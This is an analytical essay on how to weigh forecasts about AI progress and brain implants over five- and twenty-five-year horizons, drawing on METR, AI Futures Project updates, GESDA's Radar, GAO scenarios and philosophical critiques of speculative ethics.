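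Forecasters can also say in advance which evidence would change their minds. In a pilot study by METR (2025), experts and superforecasters estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration in AI progress. The experts' median was 20.5 per cent, and the superforecasters' 18 per cent, if tests showed AI outperforming human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. Both groups thought that AI beating people on day-long tasks would give them little new information, since many already expected that by 2027. Month-long projects would therefore make a better trigger than day-long ones.

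### Are AI forecasts late and neurotechnology promises early?

These records suggest that people underestimate AI, as Todd argues, and overestimate neurotechnology. Most members of the forecasting panel expected AI to manage three-hour tasks with 80 per cent reliability by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. In a survey from December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054, beyond the twenty-five-year band, for AI to solve an open mathematical problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, less than two years after the survey.

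However, some AI predictions have clearly come too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded five prominent predictions by September and found that four had come too early. These included claims that AI would make radiologists obsolete, that it would write 90 per cent of code by 2025 and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. The site selects the most prominent predictions, so its failure rate of four in five is weak evidence about forecasts in general. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario more systematically in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 per cent of the pace they had described, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent.

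Neurotechnology has exceptions too, such as NEO's quick approval. Neuralink also got permission for its trial almost exactly when Musk had hoped the first operation would take place.

The comparison between the two fields is unfair because it confuses differences between the technologies with differences between the people making the forecasts. Most of the late dates for AI came from researchers, superforecasters and the public, who had nothing to sell. The early dates for implants came from companies that needed investors and staff. AI companies also tend to give early dates, though to a lesser degree. Todd found that when their leaders said something would happen in six months, it usually took between six and eighteen months, a delay similar to Neuralink's after 2022. A fair test would need forecasts about implants from people with no stake in them, but none of the tournament's 38 resolved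 questions covered implants.

The direction of the error also depends on the kind of event. Forecasters have tended to expect test scores to be reached later than they were, but have often expected a technology to replace a profession or change the public mood sooner than it did. Revenue is an exception, since it grew faster than nearly everyone expected. An assessor judging a claim about 2031 would do better to ask who made it and whether it concerns a capability or its use than to apply a fixed correction for the field.

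### The AI Futures Project's move to 2027

In the boldest recent forecast for the five-year band, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They mean AI so capable that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best researchers without it. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, dated 10 November 2026, also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

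The forecasters' main evidence was a METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI accounted for some 80 per cent of the acceleration. The forecasters converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. Three months earlier, the chance of so large a speed-up by November had been less than 4 per cent in even the most aggressive version of their model.

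They then extended several trends. A simple projection of the AI's skill at choosing research directions gave July or September 2027. Staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. Anthropic's figures for the share of tasks it has automated gave late 2027. They also ran their existing model many times and kept only the runs that matched the 1.7 figure, which gave a median of February 2027.

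The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they rely heavily on the same estimate and on one company's data. At the low end of METR's range, AI would provide a speed-up of only about a factor of 1.2. The filtering step is also hard to interpret when a model gives an observation less than a 4 per cent chance, because the observation may have picked out the few correct runs, or the model may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues consider the possibility that their model is wrong, and say they could not reach strong conclusions about where it had failed.

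METR's estimate is hard to check. According to a summary by Globaia, it is a subjective judgement about a single laboratory, and Anthropic withheld most of the evidence METR found most informative on the grounds that it could help other developers accelerate.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, at first largely endorsed METR's findings but then changed his mind. His most important objection is that the report covers only AI research. Getting from an AI that excels at AI research to one that excels at law, surgery planning or diplomacy may require data that nobody can collect quickly, and faster research at Anthropic is not evidence about that step. The AI Futures Project's model treats the step as one more milestone of AI research. METR's report gives people who doubted this before November no reason to change their minds.

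His second objection is that METR did not rule out increased computing power as a cause of the acceleration. Anthropic may have given its researchers much more computing power for experiments, which would be sensible if AI had made them more productive. In one model he uses, doubling the usual growth rate of that power would speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.24 with no additional help from AI.

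Tadepalli also distrusts the staff surveys. In informal polls at Anthropic, the reported speed-up from AI was as high as a factor of 12. He calculates that even a factor of 7 would imply that the company would rather lose 98 per cent of its researchers than its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers what they would give up to keep the newest models, the median answer was 40 per cent of their colleagues, or 30 per cent of their computing power. He converts those answers into a factor of about 1.3. Some of the gap may arise because OpenAI's staff compared the newest models with GPT-5.2, which was already capable, rather than with no AI. But the gap is too wide to treat the factor of 12 as a measurement.

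Other observers moved towards the AI Futures Project's position. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers an AI takeover possible within six to twelve months, and that the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. In the 2022 tournament, by contrast, superforecasters gave a 1 per cent chance, and experts 9 per cent, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. The definitions differ, and the later forecasts could draw on four more years of evidence, but informed people still place similar claims in different bands. The forecasters in the AI Futures Project place AI that surpasses experts at almost everything in the five-year band because they see a trend towards it, while someone who sees no describable path from automated AI research to general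 superiority would still call it speculative.

The group's dates have also moved a good deal. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028, after the group cut its assumed doubling time for METR's horizons from 5.5 to 4 months. The group's dates hardly moved in the August update but moved sharply in the November one. Forecasters should revise their dates when new evidence arrives, but an official given only the latest date would not know how easily it could move again.

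*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) separates three predictions that people often accept or reject together: AI will automate most AI research, this will quickly produce AI far beyond human ability, and such AI will transform the world soon afterwards. Measurements support the first, which belongs in the five-year band, although its date is uncertain. People disagree about how the second would happen. The third also depends on factories, laws and customers, which have delayed more mature technologies.

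An official can prepare without first deciding who is right. She can record the disagreement and set a trigger for action, such as independent evaluators finding a similar speed-up at a second company after accounting for growth in computing power. Work on safeguards with long lead times may have to begin before that trigger is met. The forecast of a superhuman AI researcher can be checked by the end of 2027, four years before the band closes.

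## Judging what is plausible within about twenty-five years

Most methods for judging claims about 2031 stop working for dates well before 2051. A small error in an estimated doubling time produces a very large forecasting error over twenty-five years. Many devices that will be on sale in the 2040s have yet to reach a first trial, and forecasters would wait decades to find out how accurate they were. An assessor can still examine how a technology would get from the laboratory to its users.

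### Four tests of plausibility

A claim belongs in the twenty-five-year band if someone can describe a step-by-step path to it from today's technology, and no step relies on a breakthrough that nobody can explain. The description must also name the obstacles, and there must be a reason to think people can overcome each one, such as a partial success or a solution to a similar problem.

| Test | An implant that detects and relieves depression | An interface with millions of electrodes | Two people sharing thoughts |
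|---|---|---|---|
| Path | Record signs of low mood and stimulate when they appear | Add electrodes with each generation of device | None beyond sending single signals |
| Obstacles | Separating mood from other brain activity; proving lasting benefit | Heat, data, tissue damage, longer surgery | Nobody knows how to translate one brain's patterns into another's |
| Reasons to expect solutions | It has worked in one patient | Good for data, weaker for tissue and surgery | None |
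| No unexplained breakthrough | Passes | Doubtful | Fails |

*Closed-loop neuromodulation in an individual with treatment-resistant depression* (Scangos et al., 2021) describes a patient with severe depression that other treatments had not relieved. She received an implant that detected a pattern of brain activity linked to her symptoms and responded with a brief electrical pulse. This single success is a reason to think the main obstacle can be overcome, though it does not establish a treatment.

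Plausible claims can still be improbable. Suppose one route to a technology has six steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding in time if the earlier ones have. The chance of completing all six is 0.8^6, or about 26 per cent. If a second, independent route has the same chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 46 per cent. An assessor should therefore look for alternative routes as well as weak steps.

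People tend to make the mistake of finding a story more convincing as it gains detail. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested this on 115 professionals at a forecasting congress in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that it and the United States would then suspend relations. The typical estimate was 0.14 per cent for the first event and 0.47 per cent for the second, even though the second includes the first and so cannot be more likely.

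A scenario should be judged differently from a forecast. A forecast gives an event, a date and a probability, and a set of forecasts can prove badly wrong. A scenario describes one way events could unfold so that people can work out what would follow. Its value depends on whether the steps fit together and whether it reveals a problem officials had missed, and it can be useful even if the events never happen.

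### How GESDA produces its statements

GESDA's *Science Breakthrough Radar*, launched in October 2021, is a large collection of statements about the next five, ten and twenty-five years. For each topic, an academic chair brings together leading researchers for an online workshop of two to four hours. According to GESDA, participants are asked beforehand which breakthroughs lie ahead, which challenges stand in the way, and when researchers might meet those challenges. Specialists in four sub-fields speak briefly before the general discussion. GESDA's writers then draft a brief, the participants edit it and the chair approves it.

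The questions about challenges and timing come close to the plausibility tests, but none of the three requires a probability. GESDA says it wants a range of possible futures rather than agreement on the most likely one. But its published briefs usually give each sub-field one short statement per horizon, describing a development in the present tense as if it had already happened. Readers cannot tell whether all the participants expected the development or only one did. The workshops are also meant to look for opportunities rather than focus narrowly on risks, so if a brief doesn't mention a danger, that is poor evidence that the danger is small.

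GESDA's *Proceedings of the 2021 Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipation Summit* (2022) counts 216 possible breakthroughs in 18 topics. This number follows from the format, which has four sub-fields per topic and one statement per sub-field for each of three horizons. Every sub-field therefore received a twenty-five-year statement, even if its researchers had little to say about 2046.

Fewer people wrote the statements than the publicity suggests. GESDA's launch announcement credited more than 500 experts, but the content of the 2021 briefs came from 25 workshops with 104 scientists, about four per workshop (GESDA, 2022). Many others answered a survey. For the 2022 edition, GESDA contacted 8,680 researchers and 743 replied, about 9%. GESDA acknowledged that the respondents were not representative and that most were experienced researchers in Europe and North America.

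The survey produces a score called "Anticipation Potential", which risk assessors could easily misread. In 2022 an advance scored higher if researchers expected it sooner. Under the current method it scores higher if they expect it later, because GESDA now measures how much room people have to shape an advance rather than how urgent it is. A topic's score could therefore rise between editions without any change in researchers' opinions.

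### From 10,000 electrodes to millions

GESDA gives checkable numbers in its forecasts for brain interfaces. Within five years, it expects surgeons to implant devices with 10,000 electrodes in the human cortex to help people with spinal-cord injuries. Within ten, it expects implants with up to 50,000 electrodes to reach deeper areas such as the thalamus, a relay station in the middle of the brain, and to relieve pain or manage mood. Within twenty-five, it expects "whole-brain interfaces" with millions of electrodes to enhance cognition and treat memory loss and psychosis.

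The table compares these numbers with past growth, counting years from GESDA's 2025 edition and using two million for "millions". The starting points are the 96-electrode array that a paralysed man received in a 2004 trial and the 1,024 electrodes in Neuralink's first human implant.

| Year | Electrodes in one person | Doubling time since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 96 | – |
| 2024 | 1,024 | 5.9 years |
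| 2030 (five-year statement) | 10,000 | 1.8 years |
| 2035 (ten-year statement) | 50,000 | 2.2 years |
| 2050 (twenty-five-year statement) | 2 million | 2.8 years |

At the pace of the past twenty years, an implant in 2050 would have about 22,000 electrodes, roughly a hundredth of what GESDA describes. This estimate is crude because it is based on only two implants, and progress may be speeding up. In 2024 the company Precision Neuroscience temporarily laid 4,096 electrodes on the surface of one patient's brain. In June 2025 Neuralink presented a plan for 10,000 channels per implant in 2027. If the plan takes two or three times as long as announced, as Neuralink's early milestones did, Neuralink will reach 10,000 channels between about 2030 and 2033. The five-year statement is therefore possible but optimistic, and the twenty-five-year statement requires fast growth to continue for another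 two decades.

Adding electrodes also creates a new obstacle, because the implant has more data to transmit. If each electrode takes 20,000 readings a second and each reading uses 10 bits, 1,024 electrodes produce about 200 million bits a second, and two million would produce 400 billion. The implant's chip cannot transmit all of that wirelessly without heating the brain. It can instead transmit only the times when cells fire, as current implants do, which partly solves the problem.

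Materials are a harder problem. GESDA notes that today's electronics are mostly dry and rigid, while brain tissue is soft and moves, and that new materials need long testing and approval. It expects a wide range of flexible, safe materials within twenty-five years, about when it expects the interfaces that need them. Placing millions of electrodes throughout a living brain without injuring it comes closest to requiring an unexplained breakthrough, since GESDA does not say how surgeons would do it.

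"Whole-brain" also needs a definition. The same brief also states that recording the whole brain will still be a challenge in twenty-five years, because sensing every neuron produces too much data. The two statements are compatible if the interface only samples each region. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so two million electrodes would provide one electrode for every 43,000 neurons. That might be enough to regulate mood but not to copy a memory, and the privacy risks would differ between the two cases.

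The forecasts of GESDA's researchers also seem less confident than those in its briefs. On the same page, GESDA reports that its respondents expect no major breakthroughs for 12 to 15 years in the sub-field that includes these implants. Either they did not count a 50,000-electrode implant as a major breakthrough, or they expected it later than the brief's forecast.

### Predicting AI in 2051

In an earlier edition, GESDA says that predictions about AI twenty-five years ahead "have become incredibly difficult". It describes two scenarios instead. If larger models keep improving at the rate past results suggest, AI probably becomes superhuman in every domain and begins to improve itself. If scaling hits a fundamental barrier, AI matches people at many tasks, and researchers combine it with other approaches to pursue general intelligence.

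This scenario is sensibly framed because it includes the condition on which the outcome depends. But it should be clear long before 2051 whether that condition holds. In the same entry, GESDA expects researchers to learn within ten years whether scaling has reached a plateau. The first branch also partly fails the tests. The AI Futures Project has described a path to self-improving AI, but GESDA calls what follows "impossible to forecast". Specific claims about the world after that point are speculative, even if the AI arrives in the five-year band.

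In the edition's entry on alternatives to deep learning, someone also probably swapped the five-year and twenty-five-year texts. The five-year text calls predictions "inherently unreliable" that far ahead, while the twenty-five-year text describes how deep learning continues to dominate. Such a mistake is easy to miss in a collection with hundreds of statements and no probabilities.

GESDA's *2026 Executive Summary and Highlights* (2026) calls it "extraordinarily difficult" to know what comes next in AI. It describes a smooth continuation of current trajectories as unlikely and reports a growing consensus that much better AI will need new approaches. Scores on Epoch AI's index have nevertheless kept to the trend that began in 2024. A year of scores on trend does not settle what will happen over twenty-five years, but it is a reason not to treat researchers' agreement that a breakthrough is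 needed as evidence of a barrier to progress.

Some claims about 2051 depend less on AI's abilities than on slower processes. Power stations, housing and pension systems last for decades, and a child who starts school in 2026 will be about thirty in 2051. Researchers can reasonably study how today's schools would serve that child under each of GESDA's two branches without giving either a probability.

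### Checking the statements due in 2026

The period covered by the 2021 edition's five-year statements ended in October 2026. One of these statements, reported at the time in SWI swissinfo.ch's *Anticipating future technologies for humanity's well-being*, was that advances in AI could uncover patterns in brain data that offer new insights into consciousness.

The best case for counting it as fulfilled is a study by the Cogitate Consortium (2025), *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Researchers recorded brain activity in 256 people and used trained pattern-recognition software, among other methods, to test two leading theories. The results contradicted important predictions of both. This is an insight in that it narrows the possibilities, but similar software existed before 2021, and scientists still disagree about what consciousness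 is. Also, because the statement was only that AI "could" do this, no result would have proved it wrong.

GESDA's undated page *Beyond-human consciousness* has the same problem. Its shortest horizon appears to include technology that lets two brains communicate directly, as a step towards a "social network of brains". Jiang and colleagues had already done this in 2019 if one yes-or-no signal counts, but nobody has come close if it means exchanging thoughts.

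The earlier edition that discussed AI's two branches made more specific five-year predictions about the brain. They are not yet due, but some can already be partly checked. One was that implants like Neuralink's would be in human trials, recording and stimulating several brain regions at once. The trials began in January 2024, but the cursor implant only records, and from one region. Another was that companies would adopt the "third thumb", a robotic extra digit, to make workers more efficient, but there is no public sign that they have. A third depended on the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate brain tissue, producing a reference simulation for testing treatments, but the project closed in December 2024. On AI, the same edition predicted that models close to human performance in language would change programming and customer service, which they did in well under five years.

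These cases are too few to estimate GESDA's success rate. An independent panel reviewed the Radar between July 2025 and February 2026 and asked, among other things, how effectively the method identifies future breakthroughs. GESDA's summary of the review lists the questions but not the answers. Publicly scoring all 216 statements, and marking those too vague to judge, would give readers a better basis for deciding how much weight to give the next edition.

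### GAO's ten-year scenarios

GAO looks only ten years ahead and covers far fewer subjects. Its 2026 report covers three technologies: brain implants that enhance healthy people, general-purpose robots and systems for removing debris from orbit. GAO staff reviewed the scientific literature, consulted the agency's own specialists and interviewed 11 outside experts. They then wrote scenarios and derived policy questions from them.

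GAO did not use the more common method of counting how often terms appear in publications and looking for those that are becoming more popular. It considers this method useful for technologies that are nearly mature but less effective for those ten years away. One reason is that a technology may make important progress before it has a popular name. Counts can also rise because of publicity. In the years after Facebook announced typing by thought, a count of news articles would have shown growing interest in a product that was never released.

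The alternative depends on the judgement of a small group, and GAO gives no probabilities that would let anyone check that judgement later. Its account of the steps leading there is more useful, because some of them have already happened. In 2019 a company began human studies of an implant that doctors insert through a vein in the neck, without opening the skull. In 2025 a man with ALS used a wireless implant of this kind to send messages, turn on lights and feed his dog. Avoiding open brain surgery would remove one of the main reasons healthy people refuse an implant.

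GAO analyzes the implants' consequences by assuming that consumers, workers and soldiers can already get them, without judging whether that will happen. This approach reveals a conflict between security and speed that a list of privacy principles would miss. An implant that gives its user a sense of touch must respond almost at once to feel natural, but encrypting the signal to protect it from attackers may delay it. Engineers could start measuring that delay now, and the work would help patients with robotic hands even if healthy people never buy an implant.

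GAO is less careful about separating near possibilities from remote ones. It says implants could "eventually" allow both hands-free control of drones and direct communication between brains. Steering a drone is a modest extension of steering a cursor and passes all four tests.

### How accurate are long-range forecasts?

*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) is one of very few studies to check experts' probability estimates after twenty-five years. In 1988 and 1997, political experts estimated the chances that countries would acquire nuclear weapons and that national borders would change within five, ten and twenty-five years. The last of these forecasts came due in 2022. The study compared the forecasts of specialists in each subject with those of experts in other subjects.

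Specialists made more accurate forecasts than outsiders about nuclear weapons, but they had no advantage on borders, even over shorter periods. Accuracy fell on both subjects as forecasts looked further ahead, and it fell faster on borders. This suggests that if experts in a field cannot beat outsiders over five years, there is little reason to defer to them over twenty-five.

The result for nuclear weapons is less certain than it looks, because so few countries acquired them. Tetlock and colleagues tested this by rescoring the forecasts as if history had gone differently. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had built a bomb before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

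The study covered subjects that change slowly, chosen to give forecasters a fair chance. Borders stay the same in most years, so someone who always predicts no change will usually be right. Brain implants and AI change much faster, and "no change" would be a poor forecast for either. The study therefore shows that some knowledge can last twenty-five years, but not that it does in these fields.

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), a review for Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser examined past forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead and concluded that it was hard to learn much from them. Many were too imprecise to score. Forecasters rarely stated how confident they were, and the facts needed to check a forecast were often hard to find. Without a simple rule for comparison, such as assuming that a trend continues, nobody could tell whether a correct forecast had been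 difficult to make. Forecasters also had little incentive to be accurate.

Several of these problems apply to GESDA's workshops. GESDA names the participants but attributes no statement to any of them, which encourages frank discussion but prevents participants from building a track record. A simple remedy would be to ask each participant privately for the probability of a few precisely defined events and publish the spread of answers without names.

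Muehlhauser's conclusion means that there is not enough evidence to claim confidently that long-range forecasts are usually right or usually wrong. Because the questions in the tournament on extreme risks were precise, it was clear within three years that forecasters who expected little from AI had been too cautious.

### One event, two dates

The wording of a survey question can change whether experts forecast a technology within twenty-five years. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 352 AI researchers in 2016. Some forecast when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, while others forecast when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) repeated the questions with 2,778 researchers.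 The table gives the year by which the combined forecasts reached a 50 per cent chance of each outcome.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation. The date forecast for all occupations should therefore be no later than the date forecast for all tasks. Yet in 2023, asking about tasks produced a date within the twenty-five-year band, while asking about occupations produced a date 65 years after the band's end.

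The questions about occupations may have led people to think differently. Those respondents first considered particular jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, and then which job would be the last to be automated. Someone who pictures a surgeon may also think about trust, responsibility and patients' preferences, although the question was only about what machines could do. Grace and colleagues also got later dates when they gave respondents a year and asked for a probability than when they gave a probability and asked for a year.

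All three surveys came before the advances of 2025 and 2026, so their dates are outdated. The gap between the dates for the two wordings matters more, because anyone who quotes a single survey date for "human-level AI" is partly reporting a choice of wording. An average of the two dates would describe neither event. An assessor should ask both questions, show respondents any contradiction and let them revise their answers. The date in the first column also moved by thirteen years between two surveys a year apart, so even a consistently worded date needs frequent updating.

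### The promise to simulate a human brain

In July 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain Project, told an audience in Oxford that building a human brain was possible and could happen within ten years. In 2013 the European Commission chose his proposal, the Human Brain Project, as one of two flagship projects, each with a planned budget of about €1 billion. The project ran from October 2013 to September 2023 and received about €600 million. It produced a detailed brain atlas, a shared research platform and models of individual patients' brains for planning epilepsy surgery, but not a working simulation of a human brain.

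Markram's team planned to simulate a small column of rat cortex, then a whole rat brain, then a human one, as computers became faster. Computing power was a real obstacle, but there was good reason to expect progress because supercomputers had been improving at a steady rate for decades. The first machine to perform a billion billion calculations a second on the standard test, roughly the scale Markram thought necessary, appeared in 2022.

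The plan was much weaker on data. A detailed simulation needs to know how neurons connect and how strong each connection is, and nobody could measure this across a human brain. Markram and colleagues (2015), in *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry*, simulated about 31,000 neurons from a piece of rat cortex smaller than a grain of rice. A human brain has nearly three million times as many. The team had measured only a small sample of the connections, so it had to infer most of them from general rules.

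The 2009 claim therefore failed the third and fourth tests when Markram made it, and critics could see this without hindsight. In July 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the project's narrow aims and its management. In 2015, after mediation, the project replaced its leadership and put less emphasis on simulating a whole brain.

Markram's promise also did not define success. In 2012 researchers at IBM ran a simulation with 530 billion very simple "neurons", six times as many as in a human brain. By neuron count alone, this met the promise seven years early. Nobody treated the result as a human brain, because the simplified units did not reproduce what real cells do or how a real brain connects them. A usable claim would have specified what the simulation must do, such as predict how a particular patient's brain responds to a drug.

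Extending the ten-year deadline for whole-brain simulation to 2051 does not make the claim plausible, because researchers would still need a credible way to collect the data. GESDA now describes more limited advances, with "digital twins" of well-understood systems, such as the primate visual cortex, within ten years and models that help predict treatment results within twenty-five. Researchers can build and test these one region at a time, so a failure in one region would not stop work on the others.

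### Could AI shorten neuroscience's timetable?

AI has already saved years of work in mapping the brain's wiring, one of the slowest jobs in brain research. Researchers cut a brain into extremely thin slices, photograph them with an electron microscope and trace every cell from one image to the next. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) mapped all 139,255 neurons of a fruit fly's brain. AI did most of the tracing, and people spent about 33 working years correcting its mistakes. Better AI could reduce the need for these corrections, design electrodes, find promising materials and suggest the next experiment.

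How much this speeds up a whole project depends on the share of the work that AI can accelerate. If p is that share of the original time and k is how many times faster AI makes it,

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ [(1 − p) + p ÷ k]

If AI does 60 per cent of a project ten times faster, the whole project goes about 2.2 times as fast. Even if AI did that part instantly, the project would go only 2.5 times as fast, because the other 40 per cent would take as long as before.

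For implants, much of the remaining time is follow-up, which neither AI nor extra funding can shorten. Researchers also cannot speed up the course of a slow disease such as Alzheimer's, and a team studying whether an implant affects a child's development must wait for the child to grow up.

Suppose each new generation of implant needs three years of design, one year of animal testing and four years of human trials. Three generations fit into twenty-five years. If AI cuts the design stage to four months, each generation takes five years and four months, and four generations fit. If each generation has ten times as many electrodes as the last, three generations would take an implant from 1,000 electrodes to a million, and four would take it to ten million. The extra generation could therefore matter a great deal, even though AI didn't shorten any trials. The tenfold increase per generation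 is the doubtful assumption, since the last tenfold increase took twenty years.

AI could also help teams skip some generations. A laboratory that now tests three designs one after another could test thirty at once, if it had enough equipment and animals. Human trials are harder to run in parallel because the number of suitable patients and surgeons is limited. Regulators might accept shorter follow-up if an early measurement reliably predicted later failure, but researchers would first have to compare that measurement with many years of implant outcomes.

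An accurate enough simulation of brain tissue could replace some of these experiments, but researchers need measurements from real brains to build it and to know when to trust it. If an AI system designed an ideal electrode in 2028, the first five-year results in people would still not arrive before 2033. Teams that want long follow-up data in the 2040s would therefore gain more from continuing to observe today's trial participants than from waiting for better AI.

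## Whether and how to reason about speculative long-term scenarios

Nobody can describe how a speculative scenario would come about or defend a date for it, so nobody can check it against sales records, measured trends or the steps still needed to reach it. Some philosophers conclude that ethicists should mostly leave such scenarios alone. Others reply that a disaster can deserve attention even when it is unlikely. The dispute arose over nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules, but many of its examples came from brain research and AI.

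### Nordmann's case against "if and then"

In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) objected to a pattern of argument he found throughout the ethics of new technology. The argument starts with something engineers might one day build and ends with a consequence that demands attention now. For example, someone might argue that if engineers connect brains directly to machines, the machines will read people's minds, so the law must protect private thoughts. Nordmann uses the term "foreshortening" for the way such arguments turn a doubtful "if" into an assumed fact without any evidence.

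His clearest case is indefinite life extension. It is reasonable to say that if people could ever stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. In the foreshortened version, anyone who doubts that research can end ageing is already complicit in murder. Only the foreshortened version places a duty on people today, which is to support the research however small its chance of success.

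Nordmann contrasted this with climate change. "If warming continues, the sea will cover the Netherlands" has the same grammar, but people responded by asking whether the warming was real and whether they could stop it, rather than by calling for an ethics of life under water.

One of his three objections to the pattern was that it depends on credulity. In 2006 a newspaper predicted that brain implants and memory enhancement would be routine within thirty years, and defended this as the most conservative of the scenarios under discussion. The draft minutes of a workshop on BCIs that year noted that patients could send 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or about five letters, in 2006. The minutes suggested that, at a similar rate of progress, patients might communicate at the speed of natural speech by 2020.

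The date doesn't follow from the figures, because two measurements fit both exponential and linear growth. Natural speech runs at about 150 words, or 900 characters, a minute. If patients' communication speed had kept growing twentyfold every four years, it would have reached that rate by about 2013. If it had instead kept rising by 38 bits every four years, patients would have managed about 22 letters a minute in 2020.

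Another objection is that ethical concern is scarce, so time spent on incredible futures is taken from developments already under way. The last is that the questions are unintelligible. People take their standards from the lives they have, and Nordmann thought they had no basis for judging a different kind of human being. One such question is whether humanity would be better off if more people were like Gandhi. Advocates of enhancement avoid these questions by dividing a person into separate functions and asking for more of each, such as a longer life or a faster memory.

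The objection about intelligibility is the weakest of the three. Nordmann himself allowed that anyone can imagine wanting to play the piano like Glenn Gould. People can also understand a disaster that would kill them without having a standard for judging superior beings. The objection works against promises of a better kind of human, but not against most warnings.

### What physics allows and what people can build

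Much of the credulity about speculative scenarios comes from confusing physical possibility with technical possibility. Something is physically possible if it does not contradict the laws of nature, and technically possible if people can build it. A bridge from Lisbon to New York would break no law of nature, but that is no reason to expect one. Nordmann complained that people making promises about nanotechnology often inferred technical possibility from physical possibility without argument.

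Nordmann found similar reasoning in a 2006 essay by Nick Bostrom. Bostrom wrote that assuming AI to be impossible, or thousands of years away, was at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite. He concluded that it was important to consider the possibility of intelligent machines within fifty years. Nordmann compared this argument to that of creationists who want equal treatment because biologists cannot offer absolute proof of evolution. The comparison is partly unfair, since Bostrom asked his readers to consider a possibility, not to believe in it. But Nordmann was right that the failure to rule something out does not show how likely it is.

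Any use of the distinction should also be dated, because what people can build changes. A scenario that was only physically possible in 2007 may have a describable path by 2026. An assessor can therefore use Nordmann's test to judge that a scenario is speculative now, but not that it will remain so.

### Developments that the scenarios overshadow

Nordmann and Rip (2009), in *Mind the gap revisited*, made the argument about scarce attention more specific. In 2003 three researchers had warned that the ethics of nanotechnology lagged behind the science. Six years later there were more than 100 papers and reports, and Nordmann and Rip thought that much of this work was too far ahead of the science. Ethicists were discussing devices that read thoughts, which would require better sensors and also progress in slow-moving fields such as linguistics and cognitive psychology. They mostly overlooked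 deep brain stimulation, which can alter mood and even personality, and paid little attention to remote patient monitoring, which was likely to change how patients deal with doctors and hospitals.

The numbers support them, since far more people have received implants that stimulate the brain than implants that decode its signals. Nordmann exaggerated in his own description of stimulation as a series of very small lobotomies, because doctors can adjust the pulses or switch them off.

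The imbalance has not disappeared. *From technological closed-loop to human-machine trust*, a 2026 review of BCIs in elderly care, concludes that many of the ethical concerns it covers are still anticipatory. Accidental decoding of inner speech has so far occurred only in the laboratory. Evidence that long-term BCI use might change someone's personality comes mainly from patients with deep brain stimulation, the technology that Nordmann and Rip said ethicists were neglecting.

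Frightening scenarios can also damage useful research. Eric Drexler, who popularised the word "nanotechnology", described self-replicating machines that might turn the world into "grey goo". By 2004 he said that fear of this scenario was interfering with current research, and that nanoscale manufacturing did not need self-replicating machines.

Nordmann and Rip wanted "reality checks" on promises, and noted that researchers had little incentive to provide them. Such checks seem a better remedy than ignoring distant scenarios, because an unexamined promise can still attract money. Their claim about lost attention is harder to establish, since the experiments on AI headlines tested members of the public rather than funders or legislators.

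### Roache's reply and the arithmetic of unlikely disasters

The philosopher Rebecca Roache defended speculation in 2008, and King, Whitaker and Jones (2011) set out her argument in *Speculative Ethics* before criticising it. She argued that some possible futures would be extremely good or extremely bad, and that people can steer towards the good ones only if someone has judged which they are. If ethicists wait until a technology is imminent, it develops without moral guidance. On her view, an unlikely outcome can still matter if enough is at stake, just as rescuers will search for a child trapped in a cave even when they will probably fail.

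A small calculation shows what is right about this. The expected loss from an event is its probability multiplied by the harm it would do. To choose between safeguards, an official also needs to know how much of the risk each one removes:

benefit of a safeguard = chance of the event × people harmed × share of the risk removed

Suppose a funder can pay for only one of two safeguards. One would support patients whose implants fail, and the other would reduce the risk of an AI disaster.

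| | Implant failures | AI disaster | AI disaster, by a colleague's guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance within 25 years | 10% | 0.1% | 0.00001% |
| People harmed | 10,000 | 50 million | 50 million |
| Expected loss | 1,000 people | 50,000 people | 5 people |
| Share of risk removed | 50% | 1% | 1% |
| Benefit | 500 people | 500 people | 0.05 people |

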